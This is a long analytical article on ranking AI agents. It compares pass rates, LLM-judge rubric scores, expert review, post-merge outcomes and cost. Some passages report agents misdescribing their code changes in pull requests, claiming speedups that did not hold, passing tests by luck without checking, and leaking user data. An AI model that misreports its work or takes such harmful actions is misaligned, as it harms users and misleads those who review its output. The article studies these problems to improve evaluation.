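GPT-5.6 Sol falls from a tie for second place to fourth, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rises from fourth to a tie for second. The numbers are small, and Sediqin and colleagues warn that the overlapping intervals do not support a ranking. The last column also reflects inconsistency, which is not a grading error, because an agent that passes a task only some of the time has still earned those passes. Inconsistency was the most common problem on Terminal-Bench, where 76 of 180 recorded passes cleared all four checks.

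### Graders that choose different winners

Automatic graders can favor some models too. For example, experts and a GPT-4o-mini judge picked different winners on the 1,302 web-agent runs in AgentRewardBench. Huang compared the experts' labels with the verdicts of that judge and of a functional evaluator, which applies programmed checks. Two of the four error rates below are rough calculations from Huang's other figures.

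| Grader | Good runs rejected | Bad runs accepted | Error in the overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional evaluator | 42% | about 4% | 8.6 points too low |
| GPT-4o-mini | about 18% | 18% | 7.9 points too high |

The programmed checks are strict and miss many successes, while the LLM judge is lenient. Each reverses the order of one of the six pairs of agents. The LLM judge reverses the top two, which were close by the experts' labels (Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 33.9% of its runs and GPT-4o on 32.8%).

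If the judge had made errors at the same rates for both agents, Claude would have kept a lead of about 0.7 points. The judge's errors must therefore have favored GPT-4o. One possible reason is that OpenAI made both GPT-4o and the judge, but the lead was so small that a few chance errors could also have reversed it. Data on four agents aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Report length and the choice of criteria

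An LLM judge may also reward something unrelated or barely related to quality, such as length. *RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Chinese financial research reports. The researchers drew up 8,160 yes-or-no criteria from 3,079 reports by professional analysts and used them to grade ten agents on 98 tasks. Two LLM judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6 Luna, separately graded every report the agents wrote.

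On average, a report twice as long as another scored about 6 points higher with the DeepSeek judge and about 4 points higher with GPT-6 Luna. The judges may be biased toward length, but longer reports may also contain more of the analysis that the criteria require.

To distinguish between the two explanations, the researchers changed 30 reports and had the judges grade them again. Adding 40% more text, either irrelevant or copied from elsewhere in the report, did not detectably raise scores. Deleting the passages that answered one question cut the score for that question by about two-thirds. The judges therefore seem to respond mainly to content.

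The padding test could rule out only gains of more than about 3 points, though, and the relationship between length and score would predict a gain of 3.1. The test also didn't include on-topic padding, which is probably the kind an agent would write.

The choice of criteria had a clearer effect on the ranking. *RubricAtlas* distinguishes consensus questions, which most analysts' reports address, from differentiating questions, which fewer of them do. The standard score gives differentiating questions twice the weight. With the DeepSeek judge, the results for four of the ten agents were:

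| Agent | Overall score | Consensus questions | Differentiating questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.5 (1) | 67.1 (3) | 54.2 (1) |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.5 (2) | 67.4 (1) | 51.1 (3) |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 55.5 (7) | 67.3 (2) | 47.8 (7) |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5 (8) | 61.0 (8) | 43.0 (9) |

The numbers in parentheses are ranks among all ten agents. Claude Opus 5.5 stays first under five other sets of weights, but GLM-5.3 comes first when only the consensus questions count. Doubao ranks second on those questions and seventh overall. The judge's decisions are the same in every column and only their weights differ, so none of these changes in rank involves a grading error. Claude's overall lead over GLM is within the margin of error with either judge.

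Many benchmarks derive their rubric from a single expert report, and that choice matters more than most changes in the rubric's weights. When Wang and colleagues kept only the questions that each task's source report had addressed, scores rose by 10.5 points on average. The resulting ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.60 with the full ranking, compared with 0.81 for random sets of the same number of questions. A report typically covered only about half of the questions that analysts ask about that kind of subject, so an agent could gain or lose several places depending on which analyst's report the benchmark used.

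### How closely judges agree with people

The two judges in *RubricAtlas*, DeepSeek and GPT-6 Luna, gave the same answer on 85.4% of criteria. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.71. GPT-6 Luna gave scores about 8 points lower than DeepSeek did, but the two judges ranked the ten agents similarly (tau = 0.87), with the same two agents on top. DeepSeek's own agent came fifth with DeepSeek as the judge and seventh with GPT-6 Luna. Less than a point separated third place from seventh in GPT-6 Luna's scores, so this difference is not good evidence that DeepSeek favors its own agent.

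Agreement was much lower when the same judges looked for flaws in the reports' arguments, such as calculation errors or conclusions that went beyond the evidence. The median kappa across ten kinds of flaw was 0.16. LLM judges can apparently check whether a report contains a certain analysis more consistently than whether that analysis is sound. A ranking by completeness might therefore be reliable and still favor an agent whose reports are thorough but wrong.

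Two judges can also share the same mistakes, so agreement with people is a better test than agreement between judges. On EverydayBench, Huang and colleagues had two people score 72 parts of agents' work using the same instructions as the benchmark's judge, GPT-5.4. Kappa was 0.628 between the judge and the people, and 0.642 between the two people. The gap was wider on whether a web page supported an agent's claim, at 0.709 between the judge and the people and 0.810 between the people.

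By this measure, the judge scores the work nearly as well as a second human grader. But the human graders agreed only moderately with each other, and the sample covered just 16 of the 77 tasks. The comparison also doesn't show whether the judge's errors favored particular models.

The judge's scores were stable in repeated gradings. Five gradings of one agent's work on all 77 tasks gave averages between 85.5% and 86.3%. Detailed instructions helped keep the scores stable. On a sample of 50 runs, the standard deviation of a typical run's score was 1.4 points under the full procedure and 4.5 points when the judge had only one general prompt for all tasks.

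The date of grading mattered more. EverydayBench checks claims against live web pages, where prices and opening hours change. When Huang and colleagues graded the same work again after 30 days, its average score fell from 69.0% to 61.4%. An agent whose work was graded a month later than the other agents' would be at a disadvantage unrelated to the quality of that work. Grading every agent promptly avoids this problem. Three agents that ran the tasks twice, 30 days apart, ranked in the same order both times when the judge graded each set of runs immediately.

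The best evidence for rubric scores comes from *LifeSearch*, which tests agents on research tasks from work and everyday life. People ranked anonymous reports by seven systems on 30 tasks, judging them on accuracy, completeness and formatting. Their ranking closely matched the ranking by rubric score (Spearman's rho 0.89, Kendall's tau 0.81), and both had the same top four systems in the same order. Only 27 of the 5,040 possible orders of seven systems are at least that close to a given ranking, so the match is unlikely to be luck.

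The match is close even though the judge made many individual errors. On 402 criteria that experts also graded, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the benchmark's judge, agreed with them 84% of the time. Ten other combinations of judge and settings agreed with them 76% to 84% of the time. Each system's score on the 30 tasks depends on about 600 criteria. If the errors are independent and don't favor any system, they add a standard error of about 1.5 points, which is small compared with the differences between most of the seven systems.

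Repeating the grading doesn't remove errors that a judge makes consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash, with its reasoning turned off, gave the same answer in all three gradings for 99% of the criteria, but it agreed with the experts only 76% of the time. A majority vote over three gradings improved no judge's accuracy by more than half a percentage point.

*LifeSearch* shows that a rubric can reproduce people's overall preferences among systems of clearly different quality. It doesn't show that the rubric's ranking or people's ranking would match a ranking by pass rate, or that the rubric could separate nearly tied systems.

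### A disagreement in spatial biology

Sometimes a benchmark's developers can't tell which score is wrong. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (Diks, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can reach a particular scientific conclusion from raw data on where genes are active in a tissue. In one task, the agent had to identify what distinguished the parts of a tumor most closely related to its distant metastases.

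A run passes only if its final answer exactly matches the expected one, which the agent builds from a fixed list of terms. LLM judges also grade the trajectory with a rubric of key decisions, such as whether the agent made the right biological comparison. The following models all ran in the same harness, with three runs at each of 24 tasks:

| Model | Passes, out of 72 | Mean rubric score |
|---|---|---|
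| GPT-5.5 | 8 | about 63% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 8 | 46.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | about 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | about 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | about 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | about 56% |

Gemini 3.5 Flash ties for first place on pass rate, but all five OpenAI and Anthropic models score higher on the rubric. Diks and colleagues say this suggests "brittleness in either our rubrics or ground truths" (the expected answers), but they do not say which.

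The rubric scores are open to doubt because all four judges were OpenAI or Anthropic models, and those two companies' models scored highest. The judges agreed closely with one another (mean correlation 0.93), but they could share a bias toward a familiar style of work. After allowing for the task and whether the run passed, average rubric scores still differed between models by up to 38 points.

The pass counts may also be unreliable. An exact-match rule rejects a valid conclusion that differs from the expected answer, and some agents lost credit for giving an accepted answer under a different name. The difference in passes could also be due to chance. With eight passes in 72 runs, a model's true pass rate could be from about 6% to 20%, and with four it could be from 2% to 13%. These ranges overlap, so Gemini 3.5 Flash might not be better than the Claude models at reaching the expected answers.

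The two scores partly measure the same thing. Passing runs averaged 72% on the rubric and failing runs 46%, and among attempts at the same task, those with higher rubric scores were more likely to pass. Diks and colleagues reviewed 75 runs by hand, including failures with high rubric scores and passes with low ones. They found that OpenAI and Anthropic models most often did much of the analysis well and then chose the wrong final answer, while Gemini models more often grouped the data incorrectly. This difference could justify part of the gap in their rubric scores. The researchers conclude that it would take further expert audits to distinguish between a valid alternative analysis, an overgenerous rubric and an ordinary mistake.

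### Finding out which score is wrong

The most direct way to find the faulty score is for experts to review the runs on which the two scores disagree, without knowing either score or which model did the work. METR's study is a good model for the review, and it can proceed as follows:

1. Sort each model's runs into four groups: passes with high quality grades, passes with low grades, failures with high grades and failures with low grades.
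2. Draw a random sample from the two groups in which the scores disagree, separately for each model. Add a smaller sample from the other two groups, because tests and graders can make the same mistake.
3. Remove the model's name, the test result and the grade, along with anything that might identify the model. METR deleted leftover debugging files, for example. Mix in some human solutions that are known to be good.
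4. Have at least two experts review each run independently. They should answer two separate questions: whether the work does what the task asked, and how good it is.
5. Compare their answers with the two scores, and estimate each kind of error for each model.

The two questions have to be separate because low quality in working code does not mean that the tests were wrong. For a product-quality grade, the results point to the following conclusions:

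| Test result | Quality grade | Experts' finding | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Low | The work fails to do the task | The tests accepted bad work |
| Pass | Low | It works but is poor | Both scores are right |
| Pass | Low | It works and is good | The grader was too harsh |
| Fail | High | It works and is good | The tests rejected good work |
| Fail | High | It fails but is otherwise good | Both are right, unless the grade should cover correctness |
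| Fail | High | It fails and is poor | The grader was too generous |

A process-quality grade needs a different second question, since an agent can write good code in a disorderly run. The experts would have to read the trajectory and judge how the agent worked.

Suppose models X and Y each have 200 runs. X passes 120 (60%) and Y passes 112 (56%), but Y has the higher quality score. Forty of X's passes have low grades. Experts review 20 of those and find that eight don't work, which suggests about 16 false passes among the 40. Removing them would lower X's pass rate to 52%. Twenty of Y's passes have low grades. The experts review all of them and find one that doesn't work, so Y's pass rate falls only to 55.5%. If the samples from the other groups show no further errors, the rankings probably differed because the tests wrongly passed more of X's runs.

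The conclusion is still tentative because the sample is small. Eight faulty runs out of 20 are compatible with a true share of 22% to 61%, which puts X's corrected pass rate between about 48% and 56%. The experts would need to review X's other 20 low-graded passes to be more confident that Y is ahead.

Researchers can also use expert labels to correct the scores of runs that no expert has reviewed. Huang used the labels in AgentRewardBench to learn how each automatic grader's verdicts related to the experts' and then predicted the experts' verdicts on other tasks. The experts' success rate was 27.8%, and the corrected rates were 27.9% for the functional evaluator and 27.8% for GPT-4o-mini. The correction also improved predictions for an agent that Huang had left out when fitting it, though all four agents had attempted many of the same tasks. Experts would need to label runs from a new model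 that makes different kinds of mistakes.

Experts also make mistakes and disagree with each other. The maintainers in METR's study would have rejected about a third of the human repairs that their own projects had accepted. Having reviewers grade human solutions in step 3 shows how strict they are, and adding a second reviewer in step 4 shows how much the grades depend on personal taste. If the experts disagree with each other about as often as the test results differ from the grader's scores, their review can't be used to determine which score is wrong.

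## Which ranking to use when choosing a model

Pass rate and process quality rank the eight AgentLens models in almost unrelated orders, but a buyer who can choose any of them can ignore the disagreement. Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each beat the other six models on both scores, so none of those six can be the best choice, however a buyer weighs the two scores. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every score that matters and better on at least one. Neither leader dominates the other, but they are nearly tied on both scores.

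The disagreement between the rankings matters when price, access or company policy rules out the leading models. Among the remaining six models, Opus 4.6 dominates GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-4.1. That leaves Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and among these four a higher pass rate always comes with lower quality. A team that can buy only from OpenAI would have three undominated candidates: GPT-5.2-Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-4o.

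When scores are close, chance can make one model appear to beat another on both pass rate and quality when it doesn't, or hide that it does. Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2-Codex by only 0.6 points on quality, which could easily be luck. Even if their quality is equal, Opus 4.6 is the better choice because its pass rate is 13 points higher.

### How harmful a weak pass would have to be

To choose between undominated models, a buyer has to decide how much a success is worth and how much a poor one costs. A simple formula is

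$$\text{value per attempt} = p\,(v - l\,h) - (1-p)\,c$$

Here *p* is the pass rate and *l* is the share of passes that are weak. A pass is worth *v*, a weak pass also does harm *h*, and a failure does harm *c*. *v*, *h* and *c* need to be in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of developer time.

Suppose a team has to choose between Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counts Lucky Passes as weak, and loses nothing when a run fails. In 100 attempts, Opus 4.6 would pass about 77 times, with 14.5 weak passes, and Gemini would pass about 43 times, with 3.3 weak passes. Opus 4.6 would deliver 34.4 more passes, including 11.2 more weak ones. Gemini is the better choice only if the harm from each weak pass is more than about 3.1 times the value of a pass (34.4/11.2).

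A Lucky Pass also counts as a pass, so its average net value at that point is about −2.1*v*. If a pass saves a developer one hour, the average Lucky Pass would have to leave the team about two hours worse off than if the agent had never tried.

For any two models, the break-even harm is

$$h^* = \frac{(p_1 - p_2)(v + c)}{p_1 l_1 - p_2 l_2}$$

where model 1 has both the higher pass rate and more weak passes per attempt. The table gives the result as a multiple of *v*.

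| Higher pass rate | Fewer weak passes | Break-even harm if failures cost nothing | If a failure costs as much as a pass is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4o | 3.3 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-4o | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPT-4o | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Harmful failures raise the break-even point because they favor the model with the higher pass rate. Modest harm would change the choice only in the last pair, where the models' pass rates are just three points apart.

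These figures are rough. The estimate of 3.1 for the comparison of Opus 4.6 with Gemini has a 95% interval of about 2.0 to 5.5 if the runs are independent, and it rises to 3.6 without the passes that AgentLens considers valid but unusual. A team that tests every change anyway would lose little from about half of Opus 4.6's Lucky Passes, which are short runs in which the agent never tested its repair.

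The formula assumes that Lucky Passes are harmful. Sahoo and colleagues argue that agents that succeed by trial and error may behave unpredictably in large codebases or when tests are expensive, but they did not track how any of the code performed once it was in use.

### Do better scores lead to better outcomes?

Some evidence suggests that agents that work in an orderly way pass more tests. *Beyond Resolution Rates* reports that coding agents succeed more often if they gather context before editing and put effort into checking their work. On three other benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found that runs in which the agent verified its results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed. But these are only correlations with benchmark success, which the pass rate already measures.

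Evidence on real work is harder to get because developers choose which model to use for which job. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) studies a change that developers did not choose. A US export control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 10.8 points lower on the coding benchmark SWE-Bench Pro. Hua tracked the pull requests (proposed code changes on GitHub) of 297 Fable 5 users and compared them with those of 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

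The share of Fable 5 users' pull requests merged within seven days was only 1.4 percentage points higher when the model was available than during the suspension (95% interval −1.4 to 4.3). Hua also studied developers who switched to a newer Claude model. Across five such upgrades, their merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2), although the new models typically scored 5 to 18 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro.

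However, the merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already merging 93% of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, 95% were merged by the developer who opened them, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. A merge in this sample mostly means that a developer decided to keep their own work. The result shows that benchmark gains did not noticeably raise the merge rate, but it is weak evidence about whether the code got better.

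Two other outcomes are less affected by this ceiling, and neither improved clearly. After an upgrade, the share of pull requests that failed an automated check changed by 0.3 points (−1.4 to 2.0). Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not (−4.9% to 10.2%), an interval wide enough to include a useful gain.

Merges are a doubtful measure of quality in other projects too. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that the submitter also did the merging for 77.5% of merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of human ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,262 agent changes meant to make software faster. The project's history with agents predicted acceptance much better than the change itself did. Projects that had merged few of their other agent pull requests accepted 33% of these changes, compared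 with 84% for projects that had merged many. The researchers detected no difference between merged and rejected changes in their tests or reported measurements.

Qi and colleagues then ran 30 of the merged changes. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered less, and nine brought no significant gain or made the program slower. Fourteen of the 30 changed the program's behavior on inputs the tests did not cover.

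Some features of a pull request do predict whether it will be merged. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compares 406 pull requests whose descriptions badly misrepresented the code with 22,841 others. Projects merged 28% of the misdescribed pull requests and 80% of the others. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change. According to *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), unmerged pull requests also tend to be larger and to fail more automated checks. A team could add the accuracy of the description to its own quality rubric, since a reviewer can check it quickly.

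Outcomes after a merge are closer to what a buyer cares about. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) checked whether developers undid (reverted) changes within 90 days of merging them. The data run from December 2024 to July 2025 and cover five agent products, not individual models.

| Author of the change | Pull requests merged | Merged changes reverted |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 83% | 6.1% |
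| Cursor | 65% | 11.4% |
| Claude Code | 59% | 10.5% |
| Devin | 54% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43% | 12.5% |
| Humans | 76% | 11.5% |

Products with higher merge rates tended to have fewer reverts (Kendall's tau of 0.6), but five products are too few for that correlation to be statistically significant. Code quality was no better at predicting reverts. Claude Code's changes were about twice as likely as human ones to contain a pattern associated with security faults, yet developers reverted them about as often. The comparison isn't a fair test of the products, because people give them different jobs. The typical Claude Code change had 495 lines, compared with 63 for Codex. Kraishan also identified reverts from the messages on later changes to the same file, so some of those reverts may have undone other work.

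*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for up to 13 months. Lines written by agents received corrective maintenance, mainly bug fixes, at a 49% higher rate than lines written by people (95% interval 5% to 112%). Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The study shows that the work of fixing a faulty change often comes after the merge, but it compares agents with people, so it does not show which agents write code that lasts.

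None of these studies graded a model's trajectories or code on a benchmark and then tracked its code in use, and none measured production incidents. A buyer therefore has to estimate the harm of a weak pass from experience, and can use the break-even figure to see how precise that estimate has to be. If a weak pass typically does half as much harm as a good pass does good, the model with the higher pass rate is the better choice in every comparison in the table above. If it could do ten times as much harm, the buyer needs to know much more about the weak passes.

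### Matching the score to the job

When retries are inexpensive and a reliable test can confirm success, the useful score is how many tasks an agent solves within the number of tries the team's budget allows. Process quality then matters little, and choosing by single-try pass rate can lead to the wrong model. On τ²-bench, where agents handle customer service requests, Huang found that allowing four tries instead of one raised the success rates of four systems by 18 to 20 points. On ExpertCrowd-SWE, Claude Opus 5.5 solved more tasks than GPT-6 Astra within five tries, although GPT-6 Astra was more consistent.

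The check has to be very reliable, because every failed try is another chance to accept bad work. Suppose an agent succeeds on a share *p* of its tries and the check accepts a share *a* of the failures. If the tries are independent and the team stops at the first accepted result, the share of accepted results that are bad is

$$\frac{(1-p)\,a}{p + (1-p)\,a}$$

Retrying with a poor check favors the model with the higher pass rate. If the check accepts 10% of failures, an agent that succeeds 40% of the time would have bad results in 13% of the accepted cases, compared with 2.4% for an agent that succeeds 80% of the time. If the check accepts only 1% of failures, the weaker agent's share would fall to 1.5%.

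When people must maintain the code, the quality score should grade the code itself, preferably through blind review by its future maintainers. METR's study of maintainers showed that a pass rate alone can overstate how much usable code a model delivers. A process score is a poor substitute for code review because a disorderly run can end in clean code. The share of all attempts that both pass and satisfy a reviewer combines the two requirements in one easily interpreted number.

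Review practices may matter as much as the choice of model. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more changes without review. An increase of ten percentage points in unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more maintenance across projects, which doesn't prove that more review would reduce maintenance.

**Irreversible actions.** If an agent can send money, delete data or contact customers, a single cost for all failures is misleading. Kapoor and colleagues point out that web benchmarks give the same zero to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. A buyer should replace *c* with separate costs for harmless and harmful failures, and count harmful actions in every run, including those that pass. Averaging quality over only the successful runs would leave out the harm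 done in failed ones.

Testing can't show that an agent never takes harmful actions. If none occurs in *n* independent runs, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*n*, so 200 clean runs don't rule out a harmful action in 1.5% of runs. If each harmful action does 100 times as much harm as a success does good, that rate could cancel the benefit of using the agent. Limiting what the agent can do without approval would then help more than choosing a model that places slightly higher in either ranking.

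**Trajectories as training data.** Developers often train new models on the successful runs of existing ones. Conditional quality matters more here than elsewhere because the failures are usually discarded. But developers can select individual runs, so they don't need to choose a whole model by its average. In 100 attempts, Opus 4.6 produces about 63 passes that are not Lucky, compared with 33 for GPT-4o, so it supplies more usable runs despite its lower average quality.

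It is unknown whether training on runs selected for process quality produces a better model. Sahoo and colleagues say that testing this would require training the same model separately on two equally large sets of passing runs, one selected by quality and one at random, and comparing the results on new tasks.

### Adding the cost of a run

Agents with the same pass rate can differ widely in cost. Dong and colleagues could calculate costs at list prices for four of the statistically tied top ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The median cost per run for these four ranged from $0.44 to $2.47, a factor of about 5.5. The agent with the cheapest runs used the model with the highest price per token, so token prices alone would have been a misleading guide to cost.

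The decision formula can include this by subtracting the price of a run, *k*, from the value per attempt. If two models have equally few weak passes and failures cost nothing else, the more expensive one is worth buying when

$$v > \frac{k_1 - k_2}{p_1 - p_2}$$

The more expensive agent costs about $2 more ($2.47 versus $0.44). If a success is worth $50, that agent needs a pass rate at least four percentage points higher to justify its price. If a success is worth $500, an advantage of 0.4 points is enough, which is too small for current benchmarks to detect. Cost is therefore a good way to choose between tied agents for routine work, but for valuable work, agents with tied scores may still differ in pass rate by enough to outweigh the difference in cost.

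Huang ranked models on τ²-bench by success rate minus a penalty for each dollar spent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ranked first until the penalty reached 0.0514 per dollar, when o4-mini overtook it, so Claude was the better choice if a success was worth more than about $19.50. The models date from 2025 and their success rates did not differ significantly, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, buyers who value a success differently can reasonably choose different models from the same test results.

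Spending more also doesn't guarantee better results. In tests of agents on live websites, Kapoor and colleagues spent $171 on GPT-5 in one harness and $1,577 on Claude Sonnet 4 in another, and the two success rates differed by two percentage points. The most expensive model was on the Pareto frontier (the set of models that no other model beats on both accuracy and cost) on only one of their nine benchmarks. Such comparisons go out of date when prices change, as with OpenAI's o3, whose price has fallen by 80% since its release. Recording token counts as well as dollars makes it possible to recalculate the costs later.

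### The case for separate scores

Dong and colleagues propose that benchmarks report acceptance, quality and cost separately. The acceptance rate comes first, with agents grouped into statistical tiers. The average quality score comes second, with invalid results counted as zero, and can separate agents that are tied on acceptance. Cost has its own axis, so readers can see which agents offer the best quality at each price.

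The alternative is to combine quality and cost into one score, which requires an exchange rate between them. One such score would be log(quality) − *λ* log(cost), where *λ* sets the exchange rate. If one agent's programs run four times as fast as another's but the agent costs twice as much to run, it ranks higher when *λ* is below 2 and lower when *λ* is above 2, even though neither agent's results have changed.

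Dong and colleagues found that the choice of exchange rate almost completely determined the ranking on ALE-Bench. Moving the rate from 0.5 to 2 reversed 129 of 137 neighboring pairs of models. Among the newer models, those with higher contest ratings tended to place lower in the blended ranking (Kendall's tau of −0.35). The researchers conclude that the blend ranks models by cost. Benchmark authors who claim that one agent leads overall should state the range of exchange rates for which the claim holds.

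A buyer still has to combine the scores, as the value formula does. But the buyer knows roughly what a success and a failure are worth, whereas benchmark designers would have to guess one weighting for everyone. Separate scores let each buyer do the calculation with their own estimates.

Putting acceptance first doesn't suit every buyer either. On Accelerate Bench, Kimi K3 produced fewer correct programs than GPT-6.1 Terra but more large speedups. A company with one very expensive program to speed up might prefer Kimi K3, but would miss it if it considered only the models with the highest acceptance rate.

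### Testing candidates on a team's own tasks

Public rankings can narrow the field, but the pass rate, the share of weak passes and the cost all depend on the tasks and the harness. A team can measure them on its own work as follows:

1. Remove the models that price, access or policy rules out. Run the rest in the harness that the team will really use.
2. Collect finished tasks from the team's recent work, in the proportions in which they occur, each with a check that the agent can't see. If two models get different results on a quarter of the tasks, about 200 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in pass rate with one run each. With 50 tasks, the difference would have to be about 20 points.
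3. Before running anything, write down the value of a pass, the harm of a weak one and the cost of a failure, with a low and a high estimate for each. Decide how small a difference would not be worth acting on.
4. Run every model on every task, several times if possible. Record the result, the tokens, the price, the time and any harmful action, and keep the timeouts in the totals.
5. Have the people who will use the work review a random sample of each model's passes without knowing which model produced them. They should mark a pass as weak if they would have to redo part of it. Reviewing 50 passes and finding 10 weak ones puts the true share between about 11% and 33%.
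6. Discard the dominated models. For the others, calculate the value per attempt with the low and high estimates, and resample the tasks to see how often the winner changes. If one model wins throughout, choose it. If the winner depends on the harm of a weak pass, calculate the break-even point and review more passes.
7. If two models are still tied, choose the cheaper one, or use both for a while and assign incoming tasks to them at random. Random assignment prevents the harder jobs from all going to one model, which would make it look worse.

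During such a trial, the team can record what happens to accepted work, such as reverts and later bug fixes. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of developers' sessions with coding agents, offers a measure that is available sooner, the percentage of lines in the agent's final version that the developer keeps unchanged. After a few months, the team can use these records instead of guessing how much harm a weak pass does.
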